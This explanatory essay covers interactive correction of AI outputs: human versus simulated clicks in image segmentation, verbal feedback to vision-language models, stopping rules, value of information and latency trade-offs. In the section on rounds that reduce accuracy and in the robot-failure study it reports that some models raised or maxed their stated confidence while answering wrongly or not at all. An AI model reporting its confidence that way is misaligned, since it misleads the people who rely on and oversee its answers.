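To see where people click, Moskalenko and colleagues recruited 600 users through a crowdsourcing site and asked each to click once on the main object in one of 40 photographs, which gave 15 clicks per photograph. RITM turned these clicks into masks, and the researchers picked the 40 masks with the most excess area and the 40 with the most missing area. Another 1,200 people then made one correction each.

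People's first clicks were on average 15.5% of the object's diagonal away from the simulated user's click. Their corrections were further away, at 17.7% for positive clicks and 17.9% for negative ones. Some clicks were half the diagonal away. The real and simulated clicks were close together on simple convex objects such as a pizza, and furthest apart on long, thin ones such as a snake. In more than half of the samples, moving the click noticeably changed the quality of the mask.

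The study was small, and its users saw the correct mask laid over the photograph before they clicked, which could have influenced where they aimed. Antonov and colleagues addressed both problems. They collected 475,544 clicks, from computers and phones, on five sets of photographs. Each person saw the photograph for 1.5 seconds, then the target object cut out on a grey background for 2 seconds, then the photograph again, which they could now click. The researchers had tested four ways of showing the target on 100 photographs and chose the grey cut-out because it produced clicks closest to those of people who had only read a description of the object.

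About 290,000 of the clicks were corrections in later rounds. These clicks can't cover the mistakes of every future model, so the team trained a network to predict how likely a person is to click on each pixel. On photographs not used in training, a statistical test found no significant difference between predicted and real clicks in 55% of cases, compared with 14% for a simpler rule that gives higher probability to pixels near the middle of the error.

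With these more realistic clicks, segmentation models needed 5% to 29% more clicks to reach an IoU of 0.90 than with the standard simulated user. Antonov and colleagues describe this as extra annotation time, but they counted clicks, so the figure leaves out the time people spend looking for the error.

The penalty also differed between models. On one set of photographs, the smallest version of SimpleClick needed 29% more clicks, while the largest version, trained on the same data, needed 7% more. The standard test is therefore more optimistic for some models than for others. It also represents some users less well than others. The researchers sorted the possible clicks into ten equally probable groups, from most to least typical. The least typical group took between 3% and 79% more rounds than the most typical, depending on the model and the photographs, so a person with unusual clicking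 habits could find a tool much slower than a colleague does.

Even the improved simulated user is given the locations of the errors. It misses the middle of an error, as people do, but it doesn't overlook a tumour or mistake healthy tissue for one. So the full gap between people and simulated users is probably larger than 29% on hard images, and medical scans are among the hardest.

### Ten rounds by people and by a program

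Hadlich and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, with one radiologist, one medical doctor and two medical students. The four had 80 minutes to outline tumours in as many whole-body PET scans as they could. They did exactly ten rounds per scan, and in each round they clicked once on a tumour and once on the background. A simulated user did the same with the same model.

| Who placed the clicks | Scans finished in 80 minutes | Dice on the ten shared scans |
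|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 51.4% |
| Medical student | 11 | 64.7% |
| Medical student | 10 | 65.7% |
| Radiologist | 13 | 67.7% |
| Medical doctor | 12 | 72.5% |
| Simulated user | – | 78.5% |

The people annotated different numbers of scans, but the scores in the table cover only the ten that all four finished. The simulated user gained 27 points over the model's first attempt. The radiologist gained 16 points, or 60% of the simulated user's gain, and the others gained between 49% and 78% of it. A developer who had tested only with the simulated user would have expected much larger gains than these people got.

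With only ten scans, and scores that varied widely between them (standard deviations of 15 to 26 points), these results don't show that the doctor is better at this than the radiologist. The gap between people and program is more believable, since all four people scored below the program on the same scans. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement with the reference outline rather than error, because the program by definition clicks towards that outline, while a radiologist clicks towards what she believes is tumour.

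The measured gain also depends on the starting point. A separate model that takes no clicks scored 61.7% on the same scans. After ten rounds, which took six to eight minutes per scan, one student's outlines scored 3 points higher than that model's, and the doctor's scored 11 points higher. Manual outlining can take up to an hour per scan, so the tool may still save a lot of time for someone who needs a better outline than the automatic one.

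Fixing the number of rounds made the comparison cleaner. In ordinary use, people stop early on easy scans, so the later rounds contain mostly hard ones. An average taken from the logs therefore mixes the effect of another round with the difficulty of the remaining scans. But fixing the number also forced people to click when they saw nothing to correct. The radiologist commented that most cases needed only three or four updates. If that is right, more than half of the rounds may have added little or even made the mask worse. Hadlich and colleagues report the people's scores only after the tenth round, so readers can't tell which happened.

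### Budgets and prompts that differ from training

Extra clicks can make a model less accurate because its training rarely included so many. In the 100-round tests by Esmaeili and colleagues, SegVol improved at first and then got worse as clicks accumulated, most clearly on small scans. The researchers suspect that densely packed points lead it to draw the mask too small. Their simulated user also clicked on random points within the errors, instead of the usual choice, the middle of the largest error.

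They conclude that accuracy can fall when the number or style of prompts in a test differs from that in training. That is plausible, but they compared existing models and did not retrain one model with different prompt budgets, so other differences between the models could explain part of the result. Either way, a hospital should test a tool with its own users' clicks, and for a few more rounds than it expects them to need.

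The shape of the prompt matters too. nnInteractive and many similar systems reuse the previous mask, so a flaw in it carries over into the next round. In *On the Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Chattopadhyay, Demir and Niethammer (2026) tested nnInteractive and SAM-Med3D on 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled structures. They gave each model the correct mask as a prompt and then distorted it. They thickened or thinned some masks by 1 to 8 voxels, hollowed out others to leave only a shell, and shifted others by up to 3 voxels along each axis.

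Accuracy fell as the masks were thickened, thinned or hollowed out more. Masks that were too small reduced accuracy more than masks that were too big, and hollow masks reduced it least because the models could fill in the middle. The liver's score hardly changed until the distortion passed 5 voxels, while scores for the gallbladder, spleen and kidney fell at much smaller distortions. nnInteractive was more accurate with exact prompts but lost accuracy faster as the prompts got worse. SAM-Med3D may have been steadier partly because its preparation step crops the scan around the organ, which already shows the model roughly where the organ is.

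The distortions were artificial and nobody corrected the results afterward, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain per round. It does suggest that a mask missing part of a small organ is a poor basis for the next round, which a test that always starts from clean prompts wouldn't show.

### Feedback in words

A person can also correct a system by telling it what is wrong. There is often no mask to score in this case, so researchers count how many of the initial errors each round fixes.

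*InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured what each round of feedback added to the accuracy of four models that are now several generations old. One trained user gave feedback on 120 tasks, 80 of them visual logic puzzles and 20 of them text-only. The user gave a simple hint after the first wrong answer, a fuller explanation after the second, and the solution after the third.

| Model | Wrong at first, out of 120 | Fixed in round 1 | Fixed in round 2 | Fixed only when told the answer |
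|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| OpenAI o1 | 64 | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81 | 37% | 20% | 43% |

The percentages are shares of the initial errors. Across all 120 tasks, the first round raised accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points and the second by 10 to 16. Roughly a third or more of the initial errors remained after both rounds of real help.

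Those gains look less impressive when compared with random guessing. Most of the questions had four options, so a model that rules out its wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. After two wrong answers, its chance rises to a half. In the second round, the models fixed between 31% and 49% of the remaining errors, which is no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues did see o1 give different answers on different runs and apparently work by elimination.

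In a separate test on maths problems, the small model Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 67% of its errors when GPT-4o explained the mistake, and 72% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most other models did better with GPT-4o's explanations. A test of verbal feedback therefore needs a comparison round in which the user says only "wrong", because a correction may come from a second guess rather than from the explanation.

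Guessing helps much less when the answer is a moment in a long video. *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (Subedi, Bazzani and Al-Halah, 2026) studies searches through recordings from a wearable camera. The user might ask where they put a mug, and the model returns a stretch of video. The user can then reply that it happened earlier, or that they meant the blue mug. The researchers added a module that uses these replies to give more weight to the matching parts of the video. An answer counted as right if its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct stretch was at least 0.3.

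One round of feedback raised the share of correct answers from 29.8% to 33.1% on one collection of videos, from 21.9% to 26.8% on another and from 12.1% to 15.1% on a third. These averages include questions the model had already answered correctly, and much of the feedback referred to a wrong clip other than the one the model had chosen. When the feedback addressed the model's own mistakes, one round fixed 13%, 14% and 8% of them in the same three collections.

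Accuracy improved with further comments until the third or fourth, then levelled off. But the test combined independent comments on the same question, whereas in a real conversation each comment responds to the latest answer. A user who sees each new answer might do better, or might run out of useful things to say.

Most of the feedback came from another simulated user, a language model with access to descriptions of the correct clip. To check this simulation, Subedi and colleagues collected 500 comments from 11 people. The human comments fixed 5.8% of the errors and the generated ones fixed 8.6%. The comparison favors the generated feedback because the researchers had chosen cases in which it was already known to help. The result still shows that the perception model can use comments from people.

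Sometimes feedback starts with a question from the system. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models on matching descriptions to pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes. The models chose from the description alone in one condition, and in the other they could question a partner, played by GPT-5.4, before choosing. Questions raised accuracy by between 1 and 4 points for seven models and lowered it by 2.5 points for the eighth. Only one of the gains was statistically significant.

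All eight models did worse when they had no description and could only ask yes-or-no questions than when they had a description and asked no questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best with a description, fell from 87.5% to 56.7%. The experiment compares whole setups, so it can't show how much each extra question added to accuracy.

### Rounds that reduce accuracy

Wang and Rambow also counted how often models improved their answers when they changed them. Of 49 revisions, 26 changed a wrong answer to a right one, 5 changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong answer with another. Comparing only the total number of right answers before and after would show a net gain of 21, but not the five answers that got worse. Results varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected an error in 13 of its 17 revisions, while GPT-5.4 corrected none in its six, although its stated confidence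 rose by 11 points on average.

In video search, some models did worse with feedback than without it. UniTime, which is built on a large vision-language model, dropped from 25.1% to 19.9% on one collection. A person's mistaken correction can also lower accuracy. When Subedi and colleagues deliberately pointed their model in the wrong direction, its share of correct answers fell below 1%, and it took three correct comments to bring it back to 22.6%, about where it would have been without the bad one.

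*ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear record of a harmful round of feedback. The system searches large photograph collections for pictures that meet several conditions, such as a picture of someone shearing a sheep. The user marks some results as right or wrong, and the system adjusts how it weighs the evidence for each condition. After each update, it shows the average precision on a separate validation set. Average precision scores a ranked list and reaches 100% when all the right pictures come first.

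In the sheep-shearing search, the first two updates raised the score from 94.5% to 95.3% and then to 95.7%. The participant then added a single picture, and the score fell to 92.9%. They undid the update, removed the picture and carried on, reaching 95.9%. On a test set that played no part in these decisions, the score rose from 92.5% to 93.6% over the whole session.

One picture could have such a large effect because the update changes weights that apply to the whole collection. The drop may also be partly noise, because the validation set contained only about a fifth of the pictures labelled for the search and an AI model had labelled it. The participant found one of that model's labels to be wrong during the same session. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every update against the same small set risks keeping changes that happen to suit that set.

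In another session, a search for Hyundai hatchbacks, the first update lowered the validation score from 92.9% to 92.7%, but three more updates raised it to 93.7%. Undoing every round that doesn't immediately raise the score would therefore be too strict, because an early loss can come before a larger gain.

Across 17 searches, with up to ten minutes of work on each, feedback raised the average test score from 83.2% to 85.2%. Two searches got worse, and one of them lost 4.2 points. When people looked only at the top-ranked results, which is the easiest way to give feedback, the average fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. Reports of an average gain should therefore also include the number of cases each round made worse and the largest loss.

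A doctor outlining the liver on a single scan has no validation set, because the correct outline is what she is trying to find. But her software can keep every earlier mask and highlight the voxels that the last click changed. If a click on the left edge has damaged the right edge, she can see the damage and return to an earlier mask.

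## Deciding whether to ask for another round

When the doctor accepted her liver mask at a Dice score of 0.90, she assumed that another click would improve it too little to be worth the time. Checking that assumption requires expressing the improvement and the time in the same units.

### The stopping rule

The net value of stopping now is the value of the current mask minus the cost of the rounds so far. Another round is worth doing if it adds more to the value than to the cost. If every point of accuracy has the same value, round k is worth doing when

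v × E[gₖ] > c × (Hₖ + s × Lₖ) + w × (Hₖ + Lₖ)

The left side is the value of the expected gain. The right side is the cost of the person's time plus the cost of delay to whatever waits on the result. The symbols mean:

- gₖ: the accuracy gained in round k, with E[gₖ] as its average over everything the round might do
- v: the value of one point of accuracy
- Hₖ and Lₖ: the human time and machine latency of the round
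- c: the cost of one second of the person's time
- s: 1 if the person waits for the update (synchronous correction), 0 if they do other work (asynchronous correction)
- w: the cost of one second of delay to the patient, robot or dataset that needs the result

The loss from delay often changes from one second to the next. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action available later. This loss can grow steadily, or it can stay almost at zero until a deadline, and sometimes nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come. To apply this to trauma care, Horvitz and Seiver worked with surgeons to judge how much each delay in reaching a hospital would matter for each type of injury, which was simpler than modelling how the body deteriorates. A hospital could ask its doctors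 to judge in the same way how much a late outline would matter.

The rule looks only one round ahead. It finds the best place to stop if gains shrink from round to round and costs don't fall. Otherwise it can stop too early, as it would have in the search for Hyundai hatchbacks, where the first update lowered the score and the next three more than made up for it. Breese and Horvitz (2013) use a similar rule in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* for a program that must decide when to stop simplifying a problem and start solving it. They call the rule greedy because it stops as soon as one more step has no expected benefit, without planning the whole sequence.

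### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative but loosely follow the Google annotation campaign. A mask starts at 65 points of accuracy, and each round removes 40% of the gap between the current score and 90. A round takes 11 seconds of human time. One point of accuracy is worth 4 seconds of that time, the person waits for each update, and nobody else is waiting (v = 4, c = 1, s = 1 and w = 0). The last three columns show the value of each round minus the person's time, including any wait, in seconds.

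| Round | Accuracy afterwards | Gain | Value of the gain | Net, no latency | Net, 0.3 s latency | Net, 5 s latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 s | +29.0 | +28.7 | +24.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 s | +13.0 | +12.7 | +8.0 |
| 3 | 84.6 | 3.6 | 14.4 s | +3.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 86.8 | 2.2 | 8.6 s | −2.4 | −2.7 | −7.4 |

With no latency, the person should stop after three rounds. The same is true with a latency of 0.3 seconds, but at 5 seconds the third round is no longer worthwhile. The threshold is 3.4 seconds. It applies to one more round with the same system, and a choice between two systems would also have to count the rounds that the better one saves.

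The answer is at least as sensitive to the value of a point of accuracy as to latency. If a point were worth 3 seconds instead of 4, the person should stop after two rounds even if the machine responded instantly. At 6 seconds, a fourth round would be worthwhile. If a colleague with equally valuable time were also waiting for the mask, each round would use 22 seconds of their combined time instead of 11, and the third would no longer be worthwhile. A team that measures latency precisely but has never discussed what a point of accuracy is worth has probably put its effort in the wrong place.

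### Deadlines and thresholds

If a result becomes worthless after a certain time, the expected value of computing it is its value multiplied by the probability of finishing in time, as Breese and Horvitz show. Correction is slightly different because an imperfect mask already exists, so the decision to ask for another round depends a lot on whether that mask will still be available if the next one is late.

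Suppose the person in the example has finished two rounds and all 81 points count equally, so the mask is worth 324 seconds. A third round would take 11 seconds of the person's time and raise the mask's value to 338.4 seconds. If nothing can be sent until that round ends, the chance of finishing in time has to be at least 99%, since 0.99 × 338.4 − 11 is about 324. If the software sends the old mask when the new one is late, the person risks only the 11 seconds, and a 76% chance of gaining 14.4 seconds is enough (0.76 × 14.4 is about 11). On a server that misses the deadline one time in ten, the third round is therefore worthwhile only if the software can send the old mask.

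Accuracy can also matter only above a threshold, for example when a dataset rejects every mask below 80 points. A round is then worth the value of an acceptable mask multiplied by the chance that the round brings the mask up to the threshold. In the example, the first round reaches only 75 points and is worth nothing by itself, so a person who looked only one round ahead would never start. But the second round reaches 81, so the person has to weigh the value of an acceptable mask against the 22 seconds that both rounds take together. If the threshold were 90, no number of rounds would reach it, and it would be best to draw the mask by hand from the start.

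Real models do get stuck below a threshold. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports average IoU after up to seven simulated corrections, with a target of 80%. On one group of datasets, the SonoBase model scored 64.5% from a single click, 72.5% after one correction, 81.1% after three and 85.1% after seven. On another group it started higher, at 74.4%, but peaked at about 78.9% after three corrections and then fell 0.1 points. An older model, MedSAM, started from a box on the second group and reached only 60.0% after seven corrections, so a user who needed 80% would have gained nothing from them.

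Most real thresholds are less sharp. Nickisch, Kohli and Rother (2009), in *Learning an Interactive Segmentation System*, proposed a penalty that depends on e, the percentage of pixels with the wrong label:

penalty = 0 if e ≤ 1.5, and 5 − 5 / (e − 0.5)² if e > 1.5

Reducing the error from 50% to 10% lowers this penalty by only about 0.05, because both masks are useless. Reducing the error from 3% to 1.5% lowers the penalty by 4.2, and reducing it further doesn't lower the penalty any more. Nickisch and colleagues chose the 1.5% cut-off by looking at results, and they call it highly subjective. A mask that misses a cow's leg may have an error of only 0.5% and still look wrong, while an error of 2% in a dim part of the picture may not bother anyone.

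### Estimating the gain without a reference

In a test, the expected gain is calculated by comparing masks with a reference. There is no reference in actual use, so the software has to estimate the gain from indirect signals.

One signal for deciding whether to ask for another round is the model's own confidence. *BALD-SAM* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) attaches a small network to Meta's SAM and draws many slightly different versions of its final layer. Each version gives every pixel a probability of belonging to the object. The program stops asking for clicks when the total uncertainty over all pixels falls below a preset level, when no pixel offers more than a preset amount of information, or after 20 clicks.

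Uncertainty and information are different quantities here. The uncertainty of a probability p, called its entropy, is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. The information at a pixel is

h(average of the versions' probabilities) − average of h(each version's probability)

If one version gives 0.9 and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Because their predictions differ, a click there would show which is closer to the truth. If both give 0.5, the entropy is still 1 bit but the information is zero, as Sporring also points out, because a click couldn't show which version is better.

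This is a sensible way to choose where to click but a weaker guide to when to stop. Bits don't measure accuracy or time, so somebody still has to pick the preset levels. The versions also differ in only 17 parameters, so if SAM itself gets the picture wrong, they may all produce the same wrong outline.

Other signals come from the correction process. Benenson and colleagues used them to train a model that ranks masks by quality. It takes five inputs:

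- the number of clicks in the last round
- the number of the round
- the change in the mask since the previous round, measured as the IoU between the two masks
- the largest distance between a click in the last round and the previous mask
- the average of those distances

The change in the mask and the average distance between the clicks and the mask were the most useful measures for deciding whether to ask for another round. If a round of clicks hardly changed the mask, the mask is probably close to the best the system can do. Annotators click near the middle of an error, so clicks farther from the mask usually mean larger errors.

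The ranking model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained to predict IoU on about 1% of the large COCO objects. Its inputs did not include the image or the object's category, which probably helped it work on new categories. The masks it ranked in the top 70% had an average IoU of 90%, and those in the bottom 30% averaged 70%. A project could therefore leave the top group alone and spend its remaining hours on the rest.

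The model estimates how good a mask is now, but the decision to stop depends on how much the next round would improve it. Another round may improve a poor mask a lot, or the system may be unable to improve it. MedSAM gained only 0.2 points between its fifth and seventh corrections, at an IoU of about 60%, so a lack of progress can mean either that the mask is finished or that the model is stuck. The same kind of model could be trained to predict the improvement from the next round instead of the current IoU. That would require examples in which people did one more round after they would normally have stopped.

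Ordinary logs don't show whether another round would have improved an accepted mask, because people choose which cases to continue. They also don't show that a user approved every region left uncorrected. Sporring notes that the user may never have seen the region, or may have looked at it without spotting the error. A hospital could get better evidence by sending a small random share of accepted masks through one more round and having an expert score both versions. If the extra round hardly improves the scores, the hospital's doctors aren't stopping too early.

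### The value of information

A person's input also has value because it can change what someone does next. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer, calculated before anyone knows what the answer will be, the value of information. If A is an action, z is the true state of the world, e is a possible answer and U is how good the outcome is, then

value of acting now = max over A of Σ P(z) U(A, z)

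value of asking first = Σ P(e) × [max over A of Σ P(z | e) U(A, z)]

The first line sums over states, and the second sums over both answers and states. The value of information is the second quantity minus the first. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents a proof I. J. Good published in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value and has positive value only if some possible answer would change the action. Intuitively, a person who gets an unhelpful answer can still do what they had planned. Leonard Savage proved a form of this result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in unpublished notes from the 1920s.

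The delivery robot stopped in front of a dark patch is a simple example, again with invented numbers. Driving through a puddle has a loss of 0, driving into a hole has a loss of 100, and taking a detour has a loss of 20. A remote operator can always tell whether the patch is a puddle or a hole.

| Chance of a hole | Best action without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Value of asking |
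|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | drive on | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10% | drive on | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | either | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | detour | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | detour | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The robot should ask if the benefit in the last column outweighs the operator's time and the wait combined. Asking is most valuable at 20%, where the two actions are equally good, even though the robot is least certain what the patch is at 50%. Uncertainty is therefore an imperfect measure of the value of asking. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks about a person's goal whenever its entropy over the possible goals exceeds a scaled penalty for interrupting. That rule is reasonable if all wrong guesses are about equally bad, but it would give the delivery robot the strongest reason to ask at 50%.

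A more accurate outline is valuable to the doctor only if it could change the treatment. If she is checking whether a tumour has grown large enough to need surgery, and it is far below that size, correcting its edge won't help her decide. The same edge may matter a great deal when she is planning where to aim radiation.

Good's theorem assumes that asking doesn't alter the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Lou Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The assumption also fails if the scene changes while the robot waits. A click that damages a correct part of the mask violates it too, unless the user can notice the damage and undo it.

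### Asking people about perception

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, applied the formula to two image tasks, sorting galaxies into five types and finding breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. For each image, their system estimated probabilities for the correct label, for the person's answer, and for the correct label given that answer. It asked the person when the expected benefit exceeded a fixed penalty per question. The expected benefit is meaningful only if these probabilities are calibrated, so that things the system rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

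They then compared estimates trained separately with estimates trained together to get the best combined result from the person and the machine. On the galaxies, joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking questions) by an average of 39% for the simplest models and about 9% for larger ones. On the cancer slides, the improvement was only around 2%. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The jointly trained model made no errors in that group, while the separately trained one had a 29% error rate. But the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that people almost always got right. The exact figures are shaky because there were only 127 slides. A question is worth asking when the person is likely to have information the machine lacks, and the machine's uncertainty alone can't establish that.

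Robots can apply the same idea to obstacles. The planner in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) gives each doubtful obstacle a prior probability of being passable and builds a tree of the routes that would follow from a person's possible answers. The answer then helps determine which route the robot takes, as in the puddle example.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested whether AI models weigh these costs sensibly without such a planner. A simulated robot arm had failed at a task, and a vision-language model could either diagnose the cause and start a repair or ask a person first. The right repair cost 1 unit, the wrong one cost 11 in total, and a question cost 3. The simulated person gave the right cause 80% of the time, a vague reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the model's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs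 are

act: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

ask: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and not asking are equally good at p = 0.59, so a model that is right less often than that should ask. If the penalty for asking a question is 1 unit, the threshold rises to 0.82. At 6 units it falls to 0.24, and at 10 the model should never ask.

None of the six models behaved this way. When diagnosing failed grasps from camera images, they did no better than always guessing the most common cause, so they should have asked when the penalty for a question was below about 5 units and stopped asking above that. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, whatever the penalty, while Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases. Stated confidence didn't help either, since Qwen gave a confidence of 50 on every failed grasp and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.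 These were small open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and much stronger ones exist now, so other models may not behave this way.

The value of a question depends on whether the system can use the answer. Asking one question helped the four models with usable data, which then named the right cause 70% to 81% of the time, roughly matching the simulated person's reliability. But that person replied in the exact words of the answer options. When the replies were more natural, such as a remark that the object kept slipping out of the fingers, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

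Whether to ask a person also depends on what else the robot could consult. A summary of the robot's own force measurements, at a cost of half a unit, let four of the six models beat the guessing baseline without human help. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should decide whether to ask based on measured accuracy and stated costs, not the model's confidence. A sensible equivalent for correction tools is to measure each round's average gain for each type of case and use that as E[gₖ] until a better predictor exists.

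### People correct too much

People don't follow the stopping rule either. Annotators in the Google campaign accepted only 2.1% of masks without a click and often kept fixing tiny details. They stopped after one click in 4.8% of cases, after two in 8.4% and after three in 12.3%, and otherwise mostly used all four clicks.

Benenson and colleagues also found that the annotators became stricter in later rounds. Under the rule, they should have become more lenient, because the remaining errors were smaller and took longer to find. One likely reason is that annotators can see an error but not how long it will take to fix.

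An unnecessary round of correction wastes around 7 seconds, the difference between the time an average round takes and the time it takes to accept a mask. One such round for each of 2.5 million objects would waste about 5,000 hours.

Still, small errors can add up. In a simulation by the same team, the final IoU fell by 3% when the annotator ignored every error smaller than 20 × 20 pixels, and by 8% when the limit was 30 × 30. The pictures were scaled so that the object was at most 193 pixels across. Telling annotators to ignore small errors is risky unless someone has checked which size limit is safe.

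### Caps and acceptance criteria

The simplest remedy is a cap, such as the campaign's three rounds or the 20 clicks common in tests. *SkipClick* (2025) notes that without a cap, a simulated user might click forever on a mask that never reaches the target. Chowdhury and colleagues also use their cap to keep SAM within the conditions it was trained for.

A cap treats every case alike, though. With the figures from the worked example and no latency, a mask that starts at 85 points would gain only 2 points in its first round, worth 8 seconds, so the person should accept it immediately. A mask that starts at 40 would justify four rounds. A cap of three would end the second case too early and still allow wasted rounds on the first. A cap also hides how many annotators wanted to continue, because in the 70% of rounds that used all four clicks, some annotators had finished and others would have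 liked a fifth. A cap works better as a backstop, set high enough that few cases reach it.

An explicit acceptance criterion adapts the number of rounds to the case. Without one, people use their own standards. The annotators whose clicks Chowdhury and colleagues used for comparison, for example, continued until they were satisfied. But a strict criterion can require much more correction. *FocalClick-XL* (2025) reports the average number of simulated clicks needed to repair flawed starting masks, using a set of 585. For a version of RITM, raising the target from an IoU of 0.90 to 0.95 increased the average from 5.6 clicks to 11.4, and the number of masks that failed to reach the target rose from 75 to 214. For the best version of the paper's own model, the clicks rose from 2.8 to 4.3 and the failures from 35 to 53. Whether a strict standard is worth the extra clicks can therefore depend on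 the model.

Users also can't check whether a mask meets an IoU target, because they have no reference mask to compare it with. A workable criterion has to refer to something the user can see, such as "no missed tumour more than 3 millimetres beyond the outline". It also has to reflect the mask's purpose, so that the user asks for another round to fix the cow's missing leg but not a slightly blurred edge.

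A good criterion can show that a mask is unacceptable, but not whether another click will help, because the model may be stuck. *Predicting How to Distribute Work Between Algorithms and Humans* (2019) proposes predicting a mask's quality without a reference and using the prediction to decide when a person should take over from the algorithms. A doctor whose last two clicks have barely changed a bad outline should probably switch to the brush and correct it by hand.

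## Choosing between faster responses and fewer corrections

A doctor correcting an AI system's output on a scan can make many quick corrections with clicks or a few slower ones with a brush tool. The software's developers face a similar choice. They can make the software respond faster to each click, or make each click improve the result more so that the doctor needs fewer of them. The second option often slows the software, because a larger model, or one that reprocesses the whole scan after every click, requires more computation.

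### Break-even latency

Suppose two systems reach the same accuracy. If a person makes n interactions, spends H seconds on each and waits L seconds for each update, the total time is

T = n × (H + L)

A slow system that needs few interactions takes as long as a fast one that needs many when

n_slow × (H + L_slow) = n_fast × (H + L_fast)

Solving for the latency of the slow system gives the break-even latency:

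L_slow = (n_fast / n_slow) × (H + L_fast) − H

The longer each click takes a person, the longer they should be willing to wait for a system that needs fewer clicks. If a fast system needs 8 clicks and responds in 0.2 seconds, and a slow one needs 5 clicks, the slow one saves time overall as long as it responds within 2.1 seconds, assuming each click takes the person 3 seconds. If each click takes 10 seconds, that limit rises to 6.3 seconds.

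If both latencies are known, the same equation gives a break-even human time:

H = (n_slow × L_slow − n_fast × L_fast) / (n_fast − n_slow)

The slow system is better whenever a click costs the person more than this.

*InterFormer* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters on a computer without a graphics card. It reports how many simulated clicks each model needed to pass an IoU of 0.90 on a large set of photographs. The last two columns add the human time.

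| Model | Latency per click | Clicks needed | Total at 3 s of human time per click | Total at 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFormer-Tiny | 0.50 s | 5.51 | 19 s | 168 s |
| SimpleClick, base | 1.51 s | 5.62 | 25 s | 177 s |
| SimpleClick, large | 3.33 s | 4.89 | 31 s | 163 s |
| SimpleClick, huge | 7.76 s | 4.70 | 51 s | 177 s |

InterFormer is the faster choice for someone who clicks every 3 seconds. The huge version of SimpleClick saves less than one click per object, so it would have to respond within 1.1 seconds to match InterFormer's total time. It becomes faster than InterFormer only when each click takes the person more than 42 seconds. For the large version, the threshold is 22 seconds, which is plausible for a doctor who scrolls through a scan before each click.

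These thresholds are valid only if H is the same for both systems, and often it isn't. The students using the LEGO assistant worked more slowly when the assistant was slower, so a slow system may also increase human time. A system that changes more of the mask with each click also gives the person more to check.

### Processing the image and the clicks together

nnInteractive, the 3D system from the first section, uses joint encoding. It processes the image and the person's input together, from the beginning, after every interaction:

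1. The whole network processes a block of 192 × 192 × 192 voxels around the click, along with the prompts and the previous mask, and predicts a new mask.
2. If the mask reaches the edge of the block, the software widens the view by a factor of 1.5 and predicts again, up to four times the original width.
3. It then refines the rough mask at full resolution, one block at a time.

Segmenting a small tumour takes only the first step, so its mask appears within 0.2 seconds. Segmenting a whole liver takes over a second because it needs four or five refinement blocks, and each takes about as long as a complete prediction for a small tumour. The first interaction is usually the slowest, because later ones change smaller areas and need fewer blocks.

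Isensee and colleagues chose joint encoding so that prompts could influence how the network processes the image at its finest resolution. They tested nnInteractive on 12 tumours from radiotherapy planning scans. Outlining a tumour took an average of 635 seconds by hand and 179 seconds with nnInteractive, a saving of 72%.

Even 30 interactions at 0.2 seconds each would take only 6 of those 179 seconds, so doubling the response speed would save 3 seconds per tumour.

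Outlines made with nnInteractive had a median Dice score of 0.79 against a specialist's outlines, compared with 0.84 for a resident's. The difference was not statistically significant, but 12 tumours are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

### Encoding the image once

The image doesn't change between clicks, so joint encoding repeats a lot of work. InterFormer avoids this by splitting the work in two:

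1. Before anyone starts clicking, a large network converts the picture into features, which are lists of numbers describing each small region. It can do this for many pictures in parallel on a powerful machine.
2. When the person clicks, the software marks a small disk on a map of the picture as definitely object or definitely background. The map also records which other pixels the last mask assigned to the object.
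3. A small network combines the map with the stored features and draws the new mask.

Only the last two steps happen while the person waits, and an ordinary laptop can handle them. Without the first step, encoding, InterFormer-Tiny responds in 0.32 seconds. The 0.50 seconds in the table includes the encoding time divided across 20 clicks, which implies that encoding one picture takes about 3.6 seconds. If nobody has encoded the picture in advance and it needs only one or two clicks, encoding it once saves little time.

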